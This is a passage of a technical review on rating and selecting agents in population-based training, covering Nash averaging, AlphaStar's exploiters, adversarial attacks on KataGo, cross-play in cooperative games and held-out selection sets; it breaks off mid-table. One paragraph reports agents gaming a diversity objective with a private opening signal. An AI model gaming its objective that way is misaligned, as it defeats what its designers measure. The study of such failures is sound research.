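Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to stop copies from distorting a rating. The method uses a game in which two captains each assign probabilities to the workers and draw one at random to play. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of these mixtures in which neither captain can do better by changing their own. If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads probability most evenly. A worker's rating is its average result against that mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues measure results in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), but in the rock-paper-scissors example win rates give the same ranking.

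With one rock, one paper and eight scissors, the equilibrium gives rock a probability of 1/3, paper 1/3, and each scissors worker 1/24. The eight scissors workers share the third that a single one would have received. The ratings are then:

- rock: ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × 0 + 8 × 1/24 × 1 = ½
- paper: ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ + 8 × 1/24 × 0 = ½
- scissors: ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + 8 × 1/24 × ½ = ½

All ten workers correctly tie, and adding more copies would not change that. Rock therefore gets no advantage from the large number of scissors, and the tie does not cause selection to start the cycle.

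Nash averaging stops common strategies from counting too much, but it cannot account for a strategy that nobody in the population plays. If an earlier round had removed paper, leaving two rocks and eight scissors, the equilibrium would put all its weight on rock. Rock would rank first and scissors last, just as with average scores. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the data and recommend using a diverse set of agents, but copying tends to reduce that diversity.

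Ties also make selection harder. When every worker has the same rating, the metric cannot guide improvement, and breaking the ties at random means copying workers at random.

Small measurement errors can also have large effects. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins slightly more than half its matches against A, the three form a cycle and all get the same rating. If A wins slightly more than half, it beats both of the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and B's rating drops to reflect its 18% chance of beating A. A few matches between A and C can therefore determine whether B is rated equal to the others or becomes a candidate for replacement.

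The method also needs results for every pair. A population of 32 has 496 pairs, and the ratings go out of date as the workers learn. Liu and colleagues played about 22,000 matches between each pair of their ten finished teams. They used the results to choose a test panel, but still used Elo for selection during training.

Discarding redundant information has drawbacks too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that Nash averaging may base ratings on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and that it provides no way to give important tasks more weight. In a population, a worker's rank could likewise depend only on its matches against two or three others.

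### Clone-proof ratings for more than two sides

Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with any number of players and any mixture of shared and opposed interests.

Their method imagines a referee who draws a combination a of strategies, one for each player, from a distribution σ. Player p can follow the draw or ignore it and always play some strategy a′. The expected gain from ignoring it is

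δₚ(a′) = Σₐ σ(a) [ Gₚ(a′, a₋ₚ) − Gₚ(a) ],

where Gₚ is the player's payoff and a₋ₚ stands for the other players' strategies. If no player can gain by ignoring the referee, σ is called a coarse correlated equilibrium. The algorithm looks for the σ that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes that value, and repeats the procedure for the remaining strategies. The final gains are the ratings. They are never positive, and the most negative belong to the strategies that a player would most regret choosing. A copy of a strategy only adds a condition that is already there, so it changes nothing.

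In a two-player zero-sum game, deviation ratings equal Nash averages plus a constant, so they produce the same tie in the rock-paper-scissors example and become misleading in the same way when paper is removed.

Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings as a selection metric. Starting with eight random policies per player, they repeatedly rated the policies and replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They measured how much a player could gain in the full game by departing from an equilibrium among the surviving policies. Selecting on either average payoff or deviation ratings reduced this gain in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings reduced it in a game that was not zero-sum.

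The experiment supports deviation ratings in games with mixed interests, but shows no clear need for them in ordinary contests between two sides. It also involved no learning or copying. New policies arrived at random, so the pool could not fill up with one lineage. Clone-proof ratings are attractive in population-based training because the pool can fill up that way.

### Keeping old opponents

A designer can store useful opponents before they disappear from the population. Rosin and Belew (1997) kept the champions of earlier generations as opponents, in what they called a hall of fame. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a stored copy of paper would still beat rock after the live population had lost paper. But a single stored copy has little effect on an average score, so the designer also has to decide how much weight to give each old opponent.

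In *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes policies as program code for a wrestling game in which two balls try to push each other out of a ring. A new policy enters a stored pool only if it wins more than 60% of its matches against opponents from that pool. Until it does, the language model uses the match records to rewrite the code. Elo ratings within the pool determine which opponents a candidate meets and which three policies serve as examples for the next one.

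What such a gate tests depends on how it picks opponents. In Lv and colleagues' formula, the chance of drawing an opponent is proportional to e^R, where R is the opponent's Elo rating. Taken literally, the formula makes an opponent about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one rated 10 points lower, so candidates would hardly ever face anyone but the top-rated policy. They would mostly have to beat the current champion, which is a weaker requirement than beating the pool and would let the cycle continue in a cyclic game.

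A win rate can also mislead when it comes from few matches. Lv and colleagues use ten. A policy equal to its opponents has about a one in six chance of winning seven or more of them. Rewriting continues until a version passes, so such a policy would probably pass within four attempts.

After 20 rounds, newer policies had higher Elo ratings than older ones when they all played each other. The older policies were frozen, so this is better evidence of progress than a rating within a population whose members all change together. The final policy also won every match against random play and three programs that a language model had written with simpler prompts. These opponents are weak, and no strong outside wrestler took part, so the pool's ratings are poor evidence of how good the policies are.

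### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) provides the best measurements of what old opponents contribute. Its program, AlphaStar, plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which many plans have a counter-plan. AlphaStar's training league regularly stores frozen copies of the learning agents as future opponents. Highly rated agents never overwrite weaker ones in this league, so the results are evidence about opponents and ratings but not about copying.

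The researchers compared four ways of choosing opponents on a single map. They measured Elo against a set of test agents, and also each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
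| Half self-play, half harder past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play's Elo rating is only 21 points below that of the best method, a gap that predicts a 47% win rate against it. But the last column shows that the self-play agent had forgotten how to beat some of its earlier versions. A designer who looked only at Elo would see almost no reason to store old players. Training only against old players preserved more skill but led to much lower ratings, partly because the agent played many matches against opponents it already beat almost every time.

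Vinyals and colleagues favoured harder opponents by giving each past player a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that player and p is a positive number. Suppose the pool holds 99 players that the agent beats 90% of the time and one that always beats it. With equal weights, the agent meets the player it can't beat in 1% of matches. With p = 2, that player has a weight of 1 and the other 99 have a combined weight of 0.99, so the agent meets it in about half of all matches. They chose this scheme because pursuing a high average win rate can produce policies that are easy to exploit.

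When workers are selected by their average win rate over 100 opponents, losing every match to one opponent lowers a worker's average by at most one percentage point. A designer who cares about such weaknesses could rank workers by their lowest win rate against any single opponent, or by an average that gives hard opponents more weight. Ranking by the lowest win rate requires enough matches against every opponent, because otherwise one unlucky series decides the result.

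### Agents trained to find weaknesses

Stored opponents can only reveal weaknesses that some earlier agent happened to exploit. The AlphaStar league therefore also included agents called exploiters. It had three main agents, one for each of StarCraft's playable races, and three main exploiters that played against them. Each main exploiter joined the pool once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then restarted from a network trained on human games. Six league exploiters searched in the same way for strategies that defeat every player in the pool.

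In a simplified version of the league, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The whole league's score for resisting exploitation also rose, from 6% to 35% and then to 62%, so the exploiters improved both the agents' ordinary strength and their resistance to unusual strategies.

An ordinary population that selects on Elo would tend to delete exploiters, because an exploiter may beat the champion but lose to almost everyone else, which gives it a low rating. In a pool of mostly scissors, for example, paper beats the champion, rock, but loses to the scissors. AlphaStar avoids deleting its exploiters by giving them their own goal and their own rule for entering the pool. A designer who adds exploiters to population-based training needs to exempt them from Elo selection in a similar way, or selection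 will remove them before the other workers learn to defend against them.

Exploiters find only the weaknesses their training leads them to. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters given specific goals were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters. The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official servers. But they played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not test how the agents would perform against people who could study them over repeated games.

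### How superhuman Go programs lose

A highly rated Go program can still have a large weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They froze KataGo and trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during training it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It practised against older, weaker versions first, then stronger ones.

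The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions and repeated the attack. The next adversary found a different way to win, luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones.

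KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how far the program searches. At that setting, the second adversary won 95.7% of games against the version with the passing rule. When the ordinary version used 10 million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of games. Human experts learned to use the trick without help from a computer.

Both adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur, yet both adversaries lose to amateurs, so the results are strongly non-transitive. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger. That may be true among programs trained to play well, and ratings taken among such programs would then look reliable, but KataGo still lost to opponents trained only to beat it.

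A rating against a population can miss a worker's weaknesses because nobody trained the opponents to find them. KataGo illustrates the problem, although it learned through self-play rather than population-based training. Adding one adversary trained to exploit KataGo to a large pool of opponents would hardly change KataGo's average, even though KataGo would lose nearly every game against that adversary.

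To defend against known attacks, KataGo's developer added positions from adversaries' games to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained adversary still won 56% of games against the retrained program at 65,536 visits, using a larger and more elongated ring. The retraining seems to have narrowed the range of attacks that work, but it did not remove the weakness.

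Training an opponent against a frozen agent gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, which is how much more a perfect opponent could gain against it than against perfect play. If the trained opponent wins, it has found a real weakness, but if it loses, a longer or better search might still succeed, as the second attack on KataGo did after the researchers had blocked the first.

This measurement takes so much computation that it is hard to use in every round of selection. Wang and colleagues spent up to 14% of KataGo's training computation on an adversary. At that rate, attacking each of 30 workers once would take about four times as much computation as training one of them. A designer can more easily attack a few leading workers at long intervals and keep the successful adversaries in the pool, where later workers must face them. The designer should train a fresh adversary against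 the final agent, because the population has already adapted to the stored ones.

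## Selecting in cooperative and mixed-motive games

A mistake by an opponent in a competitive game helps the other side, but a mistake by a partner in a cooperative game hurts everyone, because all players receive the same reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small decision trees. An agent that plans for a perfect opponent in the competitive tree expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs, while an agent that plans for a perfect partner in the cooperative tree expects 8 points and gets 1 when the partner errs.

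In a cooperative game, a partner with different habits can hurt a worker's score as much as a partner that makes a mistake. The score therefore depends partly on how well the population has learned its own members' habits.

### Two ways to pass in a corridor

Suppose pairs of workers walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. A pair scores 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 if they collide. Six of ten workers always keep right, four always keep left, and each meets the other nine once. A right-keeper averages 5/9, or 0.56, and a left-keeper 3/9, or 0.33. Selection copies the right-keepers, which raises their scores, until all ten keep right and score 1. A newcomer who keeps left collides with all of them and scores 0.

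In a coordination game, a strategy's score rises as it becomes more common, so the population settles on one convention, and a small majority at the start can decide which. The population doesn't cycle as it can in rock-paper-scissors, where a strategy's score falls as it becomes more common.

Another worker could adapt by waiting to see which side its partner takes, which lowers both partners' scores by 0.05 points. Among five right-keepers and four left-keepers, this adaptable worker scores 0.95, while everyone else scores less than 0.6. Among nine right-keepers, it still scores 0.95, but they average 0.99, so truncation selection replaces it. Selection therefore favors adaptability only while the population is divided. If workers were instead ranked by their results with two frozen partners, one for each side, a right-keeper would always score 0.5 and the adaptable worker would always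 score 0.95.

Cross-play scores measure this kind of failure. If J(A, B) is the expected return with agent A in the first seat and B in the second, then

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A, B) + J(B, A) ],

while the self-play score is J(A, A). A and B normally come from separate training runs, since members of one population may share a convention. If ten separate populations split evenly between left and right, each has a self-play score of 1, but the average cross-play score between them is only 4/9, or 0.44.

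### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers to work out which cards to play, and the team can score up to 25 points. Because hints are scarce, strong teams give them extra meanings.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained populations of 30 to 50 workers and evolved the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions. Each worker's network controlled every seat in its games. After 20 billion steps, the best two-player agent averaged 22.73 points.

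To test agents with unfamiliar partners, the researchers switched evolution off and trained 50 separate two-player agents with the best hyperparameters from the earlier run. They then played 1,000 games with each pairing of the top ten. Every agent scored at least 20 with itself, but scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other partner. One agent used colour hints to signal that its partner could discard its fourth card, while another used them to point to a card to play. A team can lose a life when a hint is misread, and it scores 0 if it loses all its lives.

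Because these ten agents never copied one another, the test shows how many incompatible conventions the same training can produce. It does not measure the effect of copying, though a population descended from one worker would probably keep only that worker's convention.

The researchers also trained agents with another algorithm, Rainbow, whose separate runs produced nearly identical strategies. Rainbow agents should therefore play well together, but the best of them did poorly with the ten agents trained with the other algorithm. A high cross-play score between runs of one algorithm can simply mean that the algorithm always learns the same strategy.

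A designer can select agents directly for how well they play with others. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) describes an evolutionary search over sequences of hand-written rules. One run used the self-play score as its selection metric, and another used the score when playing with a fixed pool of bots. The pool included a bot that acted at random and another that took risks and gave random hints.

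Agents score lower with people than in self-play. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a contest in which 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents. The winning agent averaged 16.5 points, 4 more than the previous best agent for play with humans.

### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test coordination. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, and then plate and serve the soup for 20 points. Population-based training used only three workers. Every pair trained together, and a mutated copy of the best worker replaced the worst.

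These workers scored very well with each other but much worse with a proxy human, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. With that partner, they struggled to match the scores of a network that simply imitated human play in their place. An agent that had trained with a second imitation network, built from different recordings, did much better.

Sixty people also played, each with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained on human data again earned significantly more than the population-trained one, though the difference was smaller than with the proxy. People can learn an agent's habits during a game, which the proxy could not do.

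One kitchen, Coordination Ring, closely resembles the corridor. The cooks circle a central counter and block each other unless both go the same way round. For each part of the task, the population-trained agents usually expected one direction, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

The study used a population of three, so it provides little evidence about what a larger and more varied population would have learned. It does show that high scores between workers are not evidence of good teamwork with people. The Capture the Flag agents were good teammates for people, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may have been due to individual ability rather than coordination.

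### Unfamiliar positions and clashing conventions

Two agents can score poorly in cross-play even if their conventions don't conflict. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that most of the cross-play gap in the original Overcooked arose because a partner with slightly different timing led an agent into positions it had never encountered, where its policy broke down.

They tested this by collecting positions from games between separately trained agents and starting training episodes from them. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention. They then built new kitchens where conventions matter, because only one cook can see which dish to make and a wrong dish loses points. The table gives average scores over ten runs of each method.

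| Kitchen | Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring (original) | self-play | 214 | 96 |
| Coordination Ring (original) | self-play from varied positions | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit (original) | self-play | 163 | 59 |
| Counter Circuit (original) | self-play from varied positions | 184 | 140 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple (new) | self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple (new) | self-play from varied positions | 156 | −17 |
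| Demo Cook Simple (new) | self-play from varied positions | 170 | 112 |
| Demo Cook Simple (new) | Fictitious Co-Play | 22 | 1 |

Varied starting positions more than doubled the cross-play score in both original kitchens but left it below zero in Grounded Coordination Simple. There, self-play agents had learned private signals, such as placing an ingredient on a particular counter.

The last two rows show why a designer should select on the cross-play score rather than on the gap between it and the self-play score. Fictitious Co-Play has the smaller gap, 21 points versus 58, because its agents score poorly in both self-play and cross-play.

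### Training with frozen partners

Fictitious Co-Play did far better in the original kitchens. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) developed the method for those kitchens in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play and kept three versions of each: untrained, half as good as the final version, and fully trained. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to cook with all of them. The partners follow different conventions because they come from separate runs, and they vary in skill because they include earlier versions of each agent.

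The table gives average deliveries per game with three kinds of partner that the agent had not trained with.

| Partner | All three versions in training | Only fully trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating humans | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with more partners helped up to a point. Deliveries with the human imitator rose from 8.4 with four partners to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

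In a study with 114 people, teams with the new agent made more deliveries than teams with agents from any other method tested. One of the other methods trained 32 agents together in random pairs, without any copying, and still did worse, so agents can become too used to each other even when no lineage takes over. People also preferred an agent trained on human data to that method's agents, although teams with either made about the same number of deliveries, so the score does not fully capture what people prefer.

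Researchers often call any training with a pool of partners population-based training, even when no worker replaces another, as in Fictitious Co-Play. Results from methods without replacement are therefore evidence about partners, not about copying. A designer could still use a frozen pool like Fictitious Co-Play's to rank workers, as in the corridor example. The partners' conventions would then stay the same while the population's own conventions changed.

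### Making partners differ

A pool is useful only if its members behave differently. One way to achieve this is to reward each new partner for cooperating badly with the existing ones. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, describe methods that maximise

SP(A) − λ · max_B XP(A, B),

where SP(A) is the new partner's self-play score, B ranges over the partners already in the pool, and λ sets how much a low cross-play score counts.

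An agent can game this objective by learning an opening signal that only its own copies return, and playing badly whenever the reply is missing. Its cross-play score falls, but it may have learned no new way of doing the task. Loo and colleagues counter this by adding simulated games that start from positions reached with other partners and continue in self-play. The agent earns reward for playing well from those positions, so it can no longer treat them as a sign to stop cooperating.

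Diversity between partners is also a poor substitute for an agent's score with unfamiliar partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured how differently the members of each pool acted in the same situations. Their own pool scored 0.299, against 0.429 for a pool built by minimising cross-play. Yet the agent trained with their pool did better in cross-play and with 73 human partners. That agent had also trained in many generated kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pool. A third pool averaged 0.336 even though two of its partners acted almost identically in one kitchen, with a difference of 0.005.

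Partners may also differ because their designers shaped the reward differently. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, chose ten sets of reward weights for Overcooked, trained a population on each, and combined the resulting agents by majority vote. With partners trained on unknown weights, the agents combined using the best ways of choosing weights earned 62% to 119% more task reward than a vote among ten agents trained on the same weights.

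Their results also show that the choice of metric matters. In one kitchen, weights chosen by a language model came first on shaped reward, with 146 points against 94 for random weights, but on task reward they scored 47 and random weights scored 49. Selecting on shaped reward would have picked a team that was no better on task reward.

### What a score with strangers measures

By late 2026, language models could write policies that largely avoid the private conventions of self-play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to code policies that would cooperate with independently written partners. The models could test their code only in self-play. In one version of Yokai, a cooperative card game, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a standard reinforcement-learning method both scored 7.5 in self-play. Those scores did not distinguish the two,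 but in cross-play between separate runs, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 and the standard method scored 1.6.

Agreement between runs of one model may still come from shared habits, as with Rainbow, and Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play between runs necessary but not sufficient. In support of this, they gave models a written description of the conventions human Hanabi players use, and the resulting policies scored higher than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. The same policies scored below the strongest earlier methods in cross-play between runs, so selecting on that score would have rejected the better partner for the bot.

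Other tests with unfamiliar partners have similar limits. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains an agent with 16 partners and tests it with a separate population made by the same procedure, so the agent meets new partners but no new kinds of partner. Networks that imitate people are also limited as test partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares the movements of such networks with those of real players in three kitchens and finds that the networks do not cover the full range of human behaviour.

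### When individual and group interests conflict

The players in all these games share one reward, but in a mixed-motive game each player has its own, and what is best for one may harm the group. The designer must then choose whether to select on each worker's own return or on its group's return.

Suppose five players share an orchard that needs cleaning. A player who cleans gives up picking 4 apples but makes 10 more grow, which all five share equally. The table gives returns relative to a group in which nobody cleans.

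| Players who clean | Return of each cleaner | Return of each free-rider | Group return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | – | 30 |

In every mixed group, free-riders earn 4 more than cleaners. If 25 of the 50 agents in a population clean and groups form at random, cleaners earn 1.9 on average and free-riders earn 4.1. Selecting on individual return therefore copies the free-riders until nobody cleans and everyone earns 0.

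Group return instead favours cleaners, but only weakly. A cleaner's groups average 17.8 and a free-rider's 12.2, a difference of 5.5, while the behaviour of the other four players can change the total by 24. Everyone in a group gets the same score, so a free-rider among four cleaners gets credit for their work. If all five players instead share the setting that determines whether they clean, the group return is 30 when they clean and 0 when they don't, which makes the settings easy to compare.

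Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) built a system on this principle in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking too many destroys the supply. Players can also fine each other.

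Each of the 50 workers had a policy network. Some versions added a small reward network, which computed an extra reward for its worker from the recent rewards of all five players, so a worker could come to be rewarded for other players' success. The selection metrics counted only apples and fines, so a reward network could not raise its score simply by producing larger rewards.

In the shared version, the reward networks formed a separate population. For each episode, the program drew one reward network for all five players and a policy network for each player. It selected policies by individual return and reward networks by the five players' total return. The researchers compared this with two ways of forming groups and with a version that gave each worker its own reward network, selected by that worker's return.

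| Reward network | Groups | Collective return |
|---|---|---|
| none | random | 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| none | cooperative workers together | no better |
| one per worker | random | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| one per worker | cooperative workers together | very high |
| shared by the group | random | about as high |

Grouping cooperative workers together changes which behaviour individual selection favours. In the orchard example, workers in a group of five cleaners earn 6 each, while those in a group of five free-riders earn 0, so selecting on individual return favours cleaning. But grouping did not help workers without reward networks, probably because their learning never produced cleaners for selection to copy.

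Unlike the shared reward network, grouping also requires a measure of cooperation, and that measure can be wrong. In Harvest, the researchers counted a worker as cooperative if it earned less than the group average, but a worker that was bad at finding apples would also fit that description.

Evolving the reward networks separately also had the advantage that each network had to work with many different policies, and a selfish one could not spread just by being paired with a successful policy. However, the shared version changed both which agents used each reward network and which return was used to select it. Wang and colleagues did not test individual reward networks selected on group return, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

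Group return does not measure fairness. In Cleanup, a group can earn a high total because one player cleans while four pick apples, and returns tended to be less equal than in Harvest even when the total was high. A designer who cares about how returns are distributed has to include that in the metric or check it separately.

These groups also never met outsiders, who might not share their reward network. Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, tests this case in more than 80 scenarios. Agents first train among themselves in a game. In the test, frozen agents they have never met fill some of the player slots, and the score is the average return of the tested agents alone. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

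The orchard example shows why both kinds of scenario are needed. Four cleaners joined by a free-riding stranger earn 4 each instead of 6, so the first kind tests whether cooperation holds up when an outsider joins. But a visitor to four cleaners earns 8 by free-riding and only 6 by cleaning, so selecting on the visitor's score in that scenario would bring back the free-riders, even though every partner in the test was a stranger.

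## Selecting on held-out tasks, maps and opponents

Unfamiliar partners are one kind of held-out material. A designer can also hold out maps, whole tasks, random seeds or opponents, and copy the workers that do best on them. This favours skills that carry over to new situations, whereas selecting on training material also rewards workers for memorising it. The designer then needs a separate set that was used for neither training nor copying to measure the final result, like the one the Waymo engineers kept.

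### Three sets

The usual procedure divides the material into three sets before training starts:

1. Workers learn on the training set. Gradient steps use only these episodes.
2. At each comparison, workers play on the selection set with learning switched off. These scores determine which workers copy which, and which worker the designer keeps at the end.
3. The chosen worker plays on the test set after the designer has made every other decision.

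Most papers call the selection set the validation set. Xu and colleagues divided four collections of language-model tasks in this way.

| Collection | Training tasks | Selection tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (logic puzzles) | 161,213 | 229 | 998 |
| Nemotron (mathematics, science, programming and others) | 81,725 | 512 | 512 |
| Gaia2 (personal-assistant errands) | 458 | 153 | 189 |
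| AppWorld (errands done by writing code) | 90 | 55 | 585 |

A random split can put near-copies of a task in both the training and selection sets. Each Gaia2 task takes place in one of several simulated worlds, and each world has its own user with emails, contacts and files. Xu and colleagues put all of a world's tasks in the same set. Otherwise a model could have scored well on the selection tasks because it had learned a user's contacts during training.

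*HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a report on software that lets language models operate web pages, describes a stricter split of 20 families of eight tasks each, with four families for training, four for selection and twelve for testing. It leaves out variants that nearly duplicate another task. The researchers fixed the model, prompt and scoring program before the test, so they could not adjust the system after seeing a bad result, and they reported all 96 outcomes.

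### Why two sets are not enough

A designer who has only a training set and a selection set has to report a score on a set that the population has already adapted to. Comparing 30 workers 100 times takes 3,000 evaluations on the selection set.

Suppose the selection set contains 20 mazes, and in 12 of them the goal happens to lie to the left of the start. One worker picks up a habit of turning left first. The habit raises its success rate by 10 percentage points when the goal is on the left and lowers it by 10 when the goal is on the right. Across all possible mazes the goal is equally likely to be on either side, so the habit is worth nothing. On the selection set it is worth

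(12 × 10 − 8 × 10) / 20 = 2 points.

Running more episodes averages out luck within each maze, but it will not remove this advantage, because turning left really does work better in these 20 mazes. Selection therefore spreads the habit, and the copies can pick up others like it. Such habits are easy to find, because a split of 12 to 8 or worse, in either direction, occurs by chance about half the time. If the population accumulates ten habits worth 2 points each, its selection score rises by 20 points, but its score in a test on new mazes would not rise, except by coincidence.

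Training overfits the selection set more slowly than 3,000 consultations might suggest. Many of the consultations involve slightly altered versions of the same few policies, and each one affects training only through a decision about copying. Gradient steps on the selection set would fit it much more quickly. A larger set also slows overfitting. With 200 mazes instead of 20, a split of 60% to 40% or worse occurs less than 1% of the time.

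If a program generates the mazes, the designer can draw a new selection set for each round of comparisons and test every worker on the same mazes. A behavior that happens to suit one set then gives no systematic advantage on the next. Scores from different rounds are no longer directly comparable, but choosing which worker to copy only requires comparing scores within a round. There are rarely enough hand-made tasks to do this.

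Xu and colleagues' results on Enigmata show that a modest selection set can still rank models usefully. They trained eight models independently and averaged the scores over the last fifth of training. The model with the highest selection score got 78.0% on the test puzzles, compared with 75.4% for the average model and 73.0% for the model with the lowest selection score. In a population of eight that copied one another, the figures were 78.1%, 77.6% and 77.0%. Copying mainly improved the weaker models and hardly changed the best one.

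These figures show that the ranking carried over to new puzzles, but they don't measure how much selection inflated the selection scores. Measuring that would require comparing the population's drop from selection score to test score with the drop in the independent runs, which never used the selection set for copying. The drop in the independent runs would account for any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

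### Hyperparameters tuned on some seeds and tested on others

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance events in a run, such as a network's initial weights or an agent's starting position. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) measures how well hyperparameters chosen on some seeds work on others. One of the methods it tests is PB2, a version of population-based training that uses a statistical model to propose new hyperparameters.

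Each search had a budget equal to ten full training runs. The researchers judged hyperparameters on 1, 3, 5 or 10 tuning seeds and tested the best ones on new seeds. The table gives average scores on two small control tasks, and lower scores are better.

| Task | Tuning seeds | PB2, tuning seeds | PB2, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 305.3 | 353.7 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
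| Acrobot | 3 | 301.2 | 411.3 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| Acrobot | 5 | 228.5 | 471.8 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| Acrobot | 10 | 404.9 | 474.4 | 108.3 | 100.1 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 77.8 | 840.7 | 88.6 | 168.3 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 133.3 | 171.0 | 150.7 | 159.0 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 134.0 | 661.3 | 134.8 | 397.8 |
| Pendulum | 10 | 282.0 | 468.6 | 144.5 | 150.2 |

When tuned on a single Pendulum seed, PB2 scores better than random search on that seed but five times worse on new ones. A designer who looked only at the tuning scores would have chosen the wrong method. The figure of 840.7 is imprecise, because results varied between searches with a standard deviation of 580.

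Adding tuning seeds did not reliably help. PB2's result on new Pendulum seeds fell to 171.0 with three tuning seeds instead of one, but rose again to 661.3 with five. On Acrobot, its results on new seeds got worse with every increase in tuning seeds. Eimer and colleagues suggest that judging each setting on more seeds reduces overfitting but makes the search harder.

They found a similar gap in the video game Bigfish, where PB2's choices did about five times worse on new seeds. BGT, a later population-based method, overfitted less but did worse than PB2 when the search budget was small.

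These tests measure whether hyperparameters work in a new training run. Population-based training usually produces a trained network, which can play well even if its hyperparameters would fail with another seed. The results therefore matter most to designers who want to reuse a hyperparameter schedule.

Some hyperparameters carry over to new models. Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of their Nemotron population, mostly by taking medians, and trained eight new models with them. These models did better on the test tasks than models trained with the original hand-tuned settings, but not as well as the population.

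When the goal is a trained worker, the seeds to hold out are those that control the environment, such as layouts and starting positions. Keeping them separate takes almost no effort. For example, the tuning program in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 100,000 to its seed numbers so that none match those used for the reported results.

### Combining scores from many tasks

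A selection set with several tasks produces several scores per worker, but most selection rules need a single number. How the designer combines the scores can decide which worker is selected. In this example, random play scores zero in all four games.

| | Human score | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 10,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| Maze | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Tag | 20 | 2 | 16 |
| Fruit picking | 50 | 5 | 40 |
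| **Raw average** | | **12,502** | **2,016** |
| **Average of human-normalised scores** | | **132.5%** | **80%** |
| **The same, capped at 100% per game** | | **32.5%** | **80%** |

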